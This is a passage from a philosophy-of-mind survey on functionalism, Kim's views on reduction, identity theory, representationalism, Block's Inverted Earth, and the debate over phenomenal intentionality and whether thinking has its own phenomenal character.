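Very precise physical descriptions create a different problem, because they can exclude creatures with bodies unlike ours. One of Block's sample outputs is a left big toe moving one centimetre to the left, which a creature without toes can never produce. Block calls a theory chauvinist if it denies minds to creatures that have them, and liberal if it grants minds to things that have none, as functionalism seems to do with the robot full of little men. He argues that no version of functionalism avoids both faults.

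A functionalist can reply that only the whole system of beliefs and desires has to connect with physical inputs and outputs, so no single belief needs its own list of movements. This answers the charge of circularity in principle. But nobody has written down the whole system, and Block and Fodor point out that a list could not capture it, because there is no end to the beliefs a person can have. Scientists would need general rules that generate the roles of all these beliefs, and if Davidson is right about rationality, there may be no such rules. Kim therefore seems to me right that a definition of belief would leave no felt quality unexplained, but too confident that there is such a definition. We can define pain by its role and see what the definition leaves out, but nobody has been able to write a definition of this kind for belief.

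### Identity without a definition

Kim and a philosopher who identifies only experiences with brain states agree about the woman's belief. Both deny that believing a train is late is a kind of brain state, since a creature with a different brain could believe it too. Both can say that her belief on this occasion is a state of her brain, and that this state counts as the belief because of the role it plays. They also agree that no definition by causal role captures how her toothache feels, and both can use the inverted spectrum to show this.

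Identity theorists and Kim disagree about what follows for toothache. The theorists say that toothache is a kind of brain process, and that people can discover this without any definition, as they discovered that water is H2O. Kim thought that functional reduction was the only possible kind of reduction, and wrote that if it does not work for qualia, "nothing will".

Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin, as well as Block and Stalnaker, defend identities of this kind as the best explanation of what scientists observe. If pain always accompanies a certain brain process, the best explanation may be that the pain is that process. They can point to physicists, who explain why water freezes when cooled by identifying temperature with the motion of molecules and freezing with the formation of a lattice.

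Kim replied that identities do not explain anything. Suppose neuroscientists have explained why tooth decay makes certain nerve cells fire. If toothache is the firing of those cells, we may rewrite their result as an explanation of why tooth decay causes toothache. But the identity only lets us redescribe an event that the neuroscientists had already explained. Kim, as quoted by Melnyk, says that identities "serve only as rewrite rules". If so, a successful explanation is no evidence that identities are true.

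*Identités psychophysiques et inférence à la meilleure explication* supports Kim with a dilemma. Either the correlation between pain and the brain process is trivial and needs no explanation, or the identity is a basic fact that nobody can explain, like the laws a dualist accepts.

Melnyk answers that a hypothesis can be the best because it is simpler, even if it adds nothing to the explanation. This is close to Smart's complaint that epiphenomenalists add needless laws, and I think it is a good reply to Kim's point about rewriting. It would not persuade someone who thinks the inverted spectrum gives a reason to believe in the extra property, since simplicity favors one theory over another only when both account for everything there is.

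Kim's exclusion argument gives the identity theorist a further reply. The woman presses her hand to her jaw because her tooth hurts. If Kim is right that only what is physical, or reduces to the physical, can move her hand, and if the hurting has no functional definition, then the hurting must be a brain process. *Identités psychophysiques et inférence à la meilleure explication* argues that mental causation can justify an identity, although correlations cannot. Kim accepted every step except the assumption that the hurting moves her hand. In 2002 he wrote that perhaps we must learn to live with the view that qualia have no effects. Many people will find an unexplained identity easier to accept than the view that the hurting never makes anyone hold her jaw.

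The textbook chapter is less firm than the 2005 book. It says that Kim had given reasons why the arguments for identity did not persuade him, but had not shown that identity is impossible. It also mentions the "intriguing possibility" of reducing belief by its role and qualia by identity, which together would cover the whole mind.

Block argues in *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground* that Kim, Lewis and others who think of reduction in terms of causal roles overlook the physical basis of the mind. According to Stoljar, Block argues that if two very different creatures are both in pain, a shared causal role does not explain what makes them alike, so they must also share some internal physical property. Kim agreed that they must have something internal in common but denied that it is physical.

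### How near is near enough

Kim held that the similarities and differences among qualia show up in behaviour and can therefore be functionally defined, so qualia are not wholly outside the physical world. A woman with an inverted spectrum can still pick a tomato out of a heap of lettuce, because the two look different to her. Which look goes with tomatoes has no effects. Kim thought that the similarities and differences matter most in thinking and acting, and that only the intrinsic quality of each experience remains unexplained. He concluded that physicalism is not the whole truth but is near enough. In 2002 he said that the cup was not quite full but was more than half full, because people's beliefs and desires still cause what they do.

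This is fairly comforting about colours, since it is easy to accept that a driver stops at a traffic light because red looks different from green, and not because of exactly how red looks. It is less comforting about toothache, because the woman seems to hold her jaw because the sensation hurts, and not merely because it differs from an itch. On Kim's view, that painfulness is an intrinsic quality and has no effects.

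Stoljar objects that the phrase "near enough" is misleading. Standard dualists already accept that physicalism is true of rocks, planets and livers, and make an exception only for phenomenal properties, so he thinks Kim's position is just standard dualism. Kim does differ from Descartes, who thought that reasoning also needed an immaterial soul. But Kim's view is near physicalism only if belief reduces, and he argued much less for that than against the reduction of qualia.

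## Attempts to explain experience by content, or content by experience

Kim could hope to reduce the belief that a train is late while giving up on reducing the pain of a toothache, because he treated what a state is about and how it feels as separate matters. Horgan and Tienson (2002) named this assumption separatism, called it "profoundly wrong" and cited Kim as an example of a separatist. Separatists hold that a toothache feels like something but is not about anything, and that the belief that the train is late is about something but does not feel like anything. They can allow that some states, such as fear, have both features, but they think the two are independent even there.

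The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* (2002) traces the popularity of separatism partly to Ryle. He thought that a record of someone's sensations and mental images would not reveal whether she was human or animal, sane or mad, so these experiences had little to do with what matters about minds. Place and Smart largely adopted this view of consciousness. Putnam had a further reason for separatism. His Twin Earth thought experiment seemed to show that meaning depends on things outside the head, and if feelings depend only on what is inside it, having a certain feeling cannot guarantee that a state means anything.

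Since the 1990s, philosophers have challenged separatism in two ways. Representationalists hold that how an experience feels is a matter of what it represents, so a physicalist who explained content would have explained experience too. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality hold instead that some states have content because of their phenomenal character alone, so a physicalist could not fully explain content without explaining experience. On either view, physicalism has one basic problem rather than two. Most representationalists expect it to be the easier problem of explaining content, while Horgan and Tienson expect it to be the harder problem of explaining experience.

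### Colours as contents

Smart's speaker reports a yellowish-orange after-image, although nothing on the wall or in her brain is yellowish-orange. Representationalists such as Dretske and Michael Tye explain this without supposing that she is aware of something non-physical. They treat the colour as part of the content of her experience. Just as a child can want a unicorn although there are no unicorns, the speaker's visual system can represent a yellowish-orange patch on the wall although there is no patch. On this view, physiologists do not need to find the colour in her brain, because it belongs only to what she represents.

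Seeing a colour must involve more than representing it, since the word "red" written on a blackboard also represents a colour. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) explains, representationalists therefore add conditions. Tye requires the content to be non-conceptual, meaning that a person need not be able to put it into words, and "poised" to influence her beliefs. William Lycan appeals to the functional role of vision. These conditions must not mention how anything feels, or the explanation would be circular. Block and Chalmers accept that visual experiences have content but think they also have features that no such conditions capture.

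Gilbert Harman gave the best-known argument for representationalism in 1990. He asked his readers to look at a tree and try to attend to their experience of it rather than to the tree. He predicted that they would find only features of the tree, including its relation to them. Philosophers call experience transparent because people seem to see through it to the things it presents.

1. When people attend to an experience, they find only the features that it presents things as having.
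2. If anything else contributed to how the experience feels, they could find it by attending.
3. How the experience feels is therefore a matter of what it presents.

The argument also applies to hallucination. Suppose you see a red tomato and hallucinate another just like it to its right. The two look equally red. If the redness on the left is the redness of a tomato, it is natural to say the same of the redness on the right, although that tomato does not exist.

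Critics have looked for features of experience that people can notice but that are not part of what the experience presents. A woman who takes off her glasses sees a tree blurrily, yet the tree does not seem to have become fuzzy. Tye answers that the content of her experience does differ. Without her glasses she sees only roughly where the tree's edges are, whereas with them on she sees exactly where the fuzzy edges in a blurred photograph lie. In Christopher Peacocke's example, two trees look the same height but the nearer one takes up more of the visual field. Tye replies that vision also represents the angle each tree fills from where the viewer stands.

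These replies are good, but the second premise remains doubtful. Block thinks that experience contains "mental paint", features that do the representing, as the paint on a canvas does in a portrait. He believes that he can notice these features, while Harman denies that there are any. Even if Block is wrong about noticing them, Harman's exercise does not show that attention would reveal everything that contributes to how an experience feels. Transparency also does not show whether an experience's content explains its feeling or the reverse, even if seeing a tree could not feel as it does without presenting a tree. Uriah Kriegel has cited transparency in support of phenomenal intentionality.

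### How tracking would explain experience

Representationalists need a physical theory of content before they can offer a physical theory of experience. Dretske and Tye use tracking theories, which explain content by what a state has the function of indicating or what causes it in good conditions.

1. The way a tomato looks to someone consists in what her visual state represents, provided that the state plays the right part in forming her beliefs.
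2. Her visual state represents redness because states of that kind track redness, which is a physical property of surfaces.
3. The way the tomato looks to her therefore consists in a physical relation between her brain and the surfaces of things.

This gives representationalists a reply to Levine, who asked why a certain brain process should come with the look of red rather than green. On the tracking account, the process tracks red things, and the red quality belongs to those things rather than to the process. Levine can still ask why tracking a colour should feel like anything, since a thermostat tracks temperature and presumably feels nothing. Tye's condition about belief is meant to exclude thermostats, but it does not obviously explain why a state that meets it should feel like anything.

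The tracking account is incompatible with type identity. What a state tracks depends partly on the thinker's surroundings or history, so two people whose brains were exactly alike could have different experiences. Dretske accepted this and called it phenomenal externalism. It implies that Swampman, the accidental copy of Davidson, feels nothing when he burns his hand, if tracking depends on a history he lacks. Burge's patient is less of a problem. His ache tracks the state of his thigh, not what people call it, so a phenomenal externalist need not say that it would feel different if his neighbours used "arthritis" differently.

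The evidence that felt similarity follows neural similarity also counts against the account. If experiences of blue and purple only tracked reflectances, it is hard to see why the colours would look so alike. Representationalists can answer that vision creates an illusion by representing the colours as more alike than they are. But a tracking theory explains what a state represents by what it tracks, and a resemblance that does not exist seems a poor candidate for tracking.

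Pautz raised a further difficulty in 2017. He argued that a surface cannot look both round and square, or pure red and pure yellow in the same place, whereas a confused person can believe contradictory things. If experience, like belief, is a way of representing, it is not clear why it should have limits that belief lacks. Jeff Speaks replied that the limits may come from how human senses happen to work, and that creatures with other senses might not share them.

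### Inverted Earth

Block published the most discussed objection in 1990. He imagined a planet, Inverted Earth, where everything has the complement of its colour here, so the sky is yellow and grass is red. The inhabitants' colour words are inverted too, so they call their yellow sky "blue". Scientists knock you out, put colour-inverting lenses in your eyes, change the pigments in your body to match, and leave you on the planet. When you wake up, the lenses cancel the planet's inversion, so the sky looks blue to you. You call it "blue", and your new neighbours agree.

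1. At first, your experience still represents the sky as blue, so it is mistaken.
2. After enough years among yellow skies, the state of your visual system that used to track blue comes to track yellow.
3. On a tracking theory, your experience now represents the sky as yellow, just as your neighbours' experiences do.
4. Nothing inside you has changed, so the sky still looks to you as it did on Earth.
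5. It looks yellow to your neighbours, so you and they have experiences with the same content and different phenomenal characters.

This reverses the inverted spectrum, since your experience stays the same while its content changes. If the fourth step is right, a tracking theory of content cannot also be a theory of experience. Bartlett explains in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth* that philosophers who use it as both have to say that living under a sky of another colour will eventually change how the sky looks.

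Three claims conflict: that content depends on the thinker's surroundings, that phenomenal character is a kind of content, and that phenomenal character depends only on what is inside the head.

Dretske, Tye and Lycan deny that phenomenal character depends only on what is inside the head. They think the sky would come to look yellow to you without your noticing. Block objects that you could remember the sky on each of your birthdays and would find no change. Lycan and Tye reply that the contents of your memories would shift too. When you think, "The sky looks as blue as it did thirty years ago", your word "blue" now means yellow, so the thought is false, because the sky looked blue then.

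That reply is consistent, but it is hard to say what the change would be like. The sky would not pass through green on its way from blue to yellow. Lycan and Tye can point out that a belief about blue does not become a belief about yellow by being about green for a while either. But a word or a belief might refer partly to blue and partly to yellow during the change, and it makes much less sense to suppose that the sky could look partly blue and partly yellow without looking odd.

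Another reply is that the contents of vision would never shift. *On the Asymmetry between Twin Earth and Inverted Earth* argues that Block's lenses make Inverted Earth unlike Putnam's Twin Earth. A newcomer to Twin Earth can see the liquid there, whereas the lenses stop a newcomer to Inverted Earth from seeing the colours of things, however long they stay. This seems right about someone who wears an artificial device. It is less convincing about the creatures Levine imagined in 2003, whose eyes are on opposite sides of their heads and who are born with an inverting lens in one eye. A tomato would presumably look red to one eye and green to the other, although both eyes track the same property of the tomato and neither is abnormal for the species.

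Chalmers prefers to distinguish a colour from the way an experience presents it. He holds that on Inverted Earth the colour could change while the way of presenting it stayed the same, which preserves the link between phenomenal character and content. But he doubts that the special manner in which experiences represent can be reduced to a functional role, so his version does not make the problem easier for physicalists.

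### Pains, moods and unnoticed seeing

Tye and Lycan extend representationalism to pain by treating it as a sense directed at the body. On their view, a stabbing or throbbing toothache represents the tooth as disordered in a certain way. This fits with pains seeming to be in particular places, and they can treat pain in an amputated foot as representing damage to a foot that is not there.

However, people most want to understand why a toothache is so unpleasant, and representing a disordered tooth does not sound unpleasant in itself. Lycan responds by separating the sensory core of a pain, such as its throbbing, from its awfulness. Morphine leaves the throbbing but blocks the distress and the desire for the pain to stop, and different brain systems are responsible for the sensory core and the awfulness. He suggests explaining the awfulness by its effects on people. The morphine case makes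 this division plausible, but the division means that content explains only part of how pain feels. A functional account of the rest has to deal with Block and Fodor's creature, which is in a state with the role of pain and feels nothing.

Moods are even harder to explain by their content. Representationalists suggest that elation represents one's surroundings as beautiful and exciting, and that anxiety about nothing in particular represents that something bad is about to happen. But a person can calmly expect something bad, so anxiety must represent the threat in some special way. For vision, representationalists can appeal to the function of the eyes and visual brain. It is less clear what the corresponding system would be for a mood that affects all of a person's experience at once.

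The opposite problem is representation without feeling. A daydreaming driver may brake at a red light without being at all aware of it. Lycan answers that the driver's visual state has the red quality, but there is nothing it is like for the driver to have it until he becomes aware of it. This answer requires a separate theory of awareness, and Levine and Jackson thought physicalists could not explain what it is like to have an experience.

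Block describes an imaginary blindsight patient who learns to say, without prompting, what is in the part of the visual field where she sees nothing. She can use the information to guide her speech and action, yet she has no visual experience of it. Tye can reply that normal vision carries far richer information. Charles Siewert therefore compares such a patient with someone whose conscious vision is so poor that she can tell equally little about what is in front of her. If their representations do not differ, the difference between seeing consciously and merely detecting things does not lie in content.

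### Content that comes from phenomenal character

Horgan and Tienson agree with the representationalists that colours look like properties of objects. When you see a red pen on a table, the red appears to belong to the pen, and the pen appears to lie some distance from you in a room. They think this experience could not feel the same without presenting such a scene. But they do not think that tracking explains the feeling, and they argue that conscious thoughts have their own phenomenal character.

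Horgan and Tienson's main example is the thought that rabbits have tails. Quine's linguist could not tell whether "gavagai" meant a rabbit or undetached rabbit parts, and Quine held that there was no further fact to discover. Horgan and Tienson reply that the thinker is better placed than the linguist, because thinking that rabbits have tails is different, from the inside, from thinking that collections of undetached rabbit parts have tail-subsets. They conclude that there is a fact about which thought she is having. They also hold that a thought's content and the thinker's attitude each make a difference to what the thought is like. When she goes from believing that rabbits have tails to wondering whether they do, the part due to the content stays the same and the part due to the attitude changes.

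The difference might come from the words that run through the thinker's head, which are not the same in the two cases. To meet this objection, Horgan and Tienson use cases where the sounds are the same. Galen Strawson had described two people who listen to the same speech but have very different experiences, since only one of them knows the language. A single person can also notice such a change. "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" seems like nonsense until she realises that "dog" can be a verb and that the sentence has the same form as "Cats dogs chase catch mice". "Visiting relatives can be boring" may be a remark about guests or about making visits, and Horgan and Tienson say that hearing it one way feels different from hearing it the other.

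They then argue that phenomenal character alone is enough to give a state content. Their example is a phenomenal duplicate of you, a creature whose experiences have always been exactly like yours. It may have no body, and may be a brain in a vat that receives signals from a computer.

1. When you seem to see a picture hanging crooked, so does your duplicate.
2. The experience is accurate only if there is a picture there and it is crooked, and this is true of your duplicate's experience as well as yours.
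3. Your duplicate accepts what it seems to see, and accepting it feels the same as it does to you, so it believes that there is a crooked picture.
4. It also wonders whether to cook meatloaf for dinner and hopes that its spouse is not angry, and these states are connected with its other experiences just as yours are.
5. You and your duplicate therefore share a great many beliefs, hopes and desires, although all you are sure to have in common is phenomenal character.

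Horgan and Tienson concede that some content depends on surroundings. When you think about Bill Clinton, your twin on Twin Earth has a matching thought about someone else, and the brain in the vat has one about no one. But Horgan and Tienson hold that the content all three share is more basic, because it determines what a person would have to be like for the thought to be about him. If they are right, tracking theories leave out the most basic kind of content. Woodward similarly objects that causal relations alone cannot make a state be about anything.

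A separatist will reject the second step. Papineau would say that the duplicate's experience feels like yours but represents nothing, as he says of Pautz's solitary brain. Robert Wilson has objected that people's judgements about brains in vats come from their theories and so cannot be used to test those theories. Inverted Earth is also a problem, since phenomenal character seems to stay the same there while content changes. Chen (2021), in *Converse Intentionalism and Experiential Content*, argues that philosophers on both sides should therefore stop assuming that experiences which feel the same have the same content, and proposes that they do if they also play the same psychological role. Horgan and Tienson could answer that only the content that depends on surroundings changes, and that the sky is still presented in the same way. That is a fair reply, though they rely on introspection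 to show that there is such a way of presenting it.

### Beliefs that nobody is thinking about

A dispositional or "standing" belief, such as the belief that Paris is in France, does not feel like anything when the person who holds it isn't thinking of it, so defenders of phenomenal intentionality have to explain how it could be about Paris. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016, revised May 2026) describes several answers.

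John Searle holds that an unconscious belief is a disposition to have conscious thoughts and takes its content from them. Peacocke objects that a man may sincerely think, whenever the subject comes up, that women are as able as men, and yet treat them as less able. It is natural to say that he has a sexist belief that his conscious thoughts do not express. Searle could reply that the man has no such belief and only acts as if he did, but then beliefs could not explain much of what people use them to explain.

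Strawson, David Pitt and Angela Mendelovici take the more drastic view that standing beliefs are not strictly about anything. They hold that a person who believes that Paris is in France is ready to think so, and only the thought itself is about Paris. Kriegel has proposed that an unconscious state has a certain content if an ideal interpreter, perfectly rational and aware of all the relevant facts, would be disposed to interpret it that way. The content then comes from the interpreter's own conscious states. This proposal covers both standing beliefs and the unconscious states that scientists describe in vision and language, but it makes what a person believes depend on how an imaginary being would interpret her.

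Some of these disagreements are about words. All sides accept that unconscious states guide behaviour and track things, and that scientists find it useful to assign them contents. But if this is enough to explain what a frog's signal or a standing belief does, separatists will ask what phenomenal character adds. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality usually answer that it makes content definite. On this view, an unconscious state is about rabbits rather than rabbit parts only to the extent that it is useful to interpret it that way.

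### How content would inherit the problem of experience

George Graham, Horgan and Tienson have turned this answer into an argument.

1. There is generally a definite fact about what someone is thinking, for instance that she is thinking of rabbits and not of rabbit parts.
2. Quine and Kripke's sceptic were right that the physical facts do not settle it.
3. The only other thing that could settle it is what the thinking is like.
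4. What people think therefore depends on what their thinking is like.

Graham, Horgan and Tienson can answer Kripke's point about headaches by saying that the phenomenal character of a thought, unlike that of a headache, is already directed at what the thinker is thinking about. When asked how an experience can fix what a thought is about, Strawson answered, "It just can." Pautz objects that this is little more than an assertion. He adds that they have not shown that every physicalist reply to Kripke fails, and that they overlook the possibility that sensory experience, together with the functional facts, makes thoughts as definite as they are.

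If Horgan and Tienson are right, the problem of content is part of the problem of experience, and explaining why a brain state feels as it does includes explaining why it is directed at one thing rather than another. Kim could no longer hold that belief, at least, can be reduced, because a conscious belief would contain the felt qualities he could not reduce. Illusionists would also face a difficulty. They explain felt qualities as a mistake that people make about their own states, and a mistake requires content. If content comes from felt qualities, people could not make that mistake without having felt qualities.

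Phenomenal intentionality does not by itself make physicalism false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone could accept both by holding that phenomenal character reduces to tracking or to functional role. Content would then have a physical explanation by way of experience. Brian Loar, who helped found the phenomenal intentionality programme, was not a dualist. But the determinacy argument rules out this combination, because its second premise denies that the physical facts settle what people think. Graham, Horgan and Tienson admit that their position may be "tantamount to dualism".

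Many physicalists find even the milder version unwelcome. Pitt, in *Loar's Compromised Internalism*, reports hearing Fodor call it "intellectual suicide" to accept an essential link between content and consciousness. Pitt accepts the link, and adds that nobody will explain consciousness soon. Fodor's worry is strategic, that one should not tie a problem on which there is some progress to one on which there is much less. It is not evidence that content and consciousness are independent.

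Supporters of the programme disagree about what it is to have a content. In *Is Intentionality a Relation?* (2024), Bourget and Mendelovici set out three views, on which it is a relation to ordinary things, a relation to abstract contents, or simply an aspect of the thinker's own state. If the third view is right, physicalists need not explain how a brain can be related to a proposition, but must explain how such a state can be about anything outside the person.

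### Whether thinking has a feel of its own

Much of this depends on whether conscious thought has a phenomenal character beyond that of the words, images and emotions that come with it. Both sides agree that hearing French is a different experience for someone who understands it than for someone who does not. Sceptics such as Tye reply that the person who understands also hears where the words begin and end, forms images of what the speaker describes and reacts emotionally to what is said. These differences may account for the whole contrast.

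Defenders have therefore looked for thoughts that involve no imagery. Siewert describes meeting a friend who asks, "Did you bring the book?" At first he has no idea which book she means, and then he suddenly realises, without saying or picturing anything. Horgan and Tienson give the example of a cook who reaches into a cupboard for a tool, knowing where it is, while talking about philosophy. William Robinson and Tye say that when they examine their own sudden realisations, they find less than Siewert does. Arguments from a philosopher's own experience tend to end in this kind of disagreement.

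The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has collected other people's reports more systematically. His participants carry a beeper that sounds at random moments during an ordinary day. They note whatever was in their experience just before the beep, and an interviewer later questions them closely, trying not to suggest answers. In *The Phenomena of Inner Experience* (2008), Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt used this method with 30 college students and examined ten moments from each. The students reported inner speech in about 26 per cent of the moments and seeing something in imagination in about 34 per cent. In about 22 per cent they reported what Hurlburt calls unsymbolised thinking, which is having a definite thought without being aware of any words, images or other symbols. In one of his examples, a woman wonders whether a friend will come in his car or his truck, with no words or pictures for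 either in her experience. The frequencies varied widely between students.

Peter Carruthers has objected that people interpret themselves quickly and without noticing. A student who remembers no words may work out from the situation what she must have been wondering, and report it as something she experienced. She may also have had fragments of inner speech or a faint image, and forgotten them by the time she wrote her note. Hurlburt's interviews are meant to catch such errors, but an interviewer cannot compare a report with the experience itself.

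Even if the reports are accurate, they support less than Horgan and Tienson need. A student can know what she was wondering without the wondering having felt like anything. Pitt denies this. He argues that people can tell without inference that they are thinking rather than smelling something, and thinking about chemical bonds rather than beer, and that they could do this only if the conscious states felt different. Levine has proposed a simpler explanation, that the thinker forms a further, correct thought about what she is thinking, and a beeper study could not decide between the two explanations.

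Also, even if thought has a feel of its own, it does not follow that each thought has a different one. Every thought might come with the same general sense of understanding, which would not determine whether someone was thinking of rabbits or of rabbit parts. Wilson tested on himself the stronger claim that each thought feels different. He thought that George Bush was president and noticed images and sounds from a televised speech. After a short break he had the same thought again and noticed no such images or sounds. Defenders can say that different feelings may carry the same content, but then they cannot say that a thought's feel is as individual as its content.

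Mendelovici has devised a comparison that controls for imagery better than most. A figure with a thousand sides and a figure with a million sides both look like circles. Suppose one person mistakenly calls the first a "megagon", and another correctly uses the word for the second. They may have the same images and inner words while thinking of different shapes. If what this is like differs between them, thought has a phenomenal character of its own. Mendelovici concludes that the feel of thinking is too limited to account for all the contents people ordinarily assign to thoughts, and David Bourget defended a similar view in 2025. Lennon, by contrast, has argued that thinking has its own feel, based on the case of people with aphantasia, who do not form mental images.

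Even if the feel of thinking is thin, one can still hold that sensory experience is the original source of content. Loar thought that concepts get their content from their connections with perception, and Pautz gives sensory experience a similar role. Pitt objects that nothing one could see or hear has the content of "logical necessity" or "infinitesimal", and that it is not obvious how connections with sensory concepts could supply it. His book *The Quality of Thought* (2024) develops his own view, that the feel of a thought is its content. Loar and Pautz could instead say, as a functionalist would, that abstract concepts get most of their content from their functional roles. Phenomenal character would then explain the content of thoughts about tomatoes, but it would contribute much less to the content of thoughts about arithmetic, where Kripke's sceptic began.
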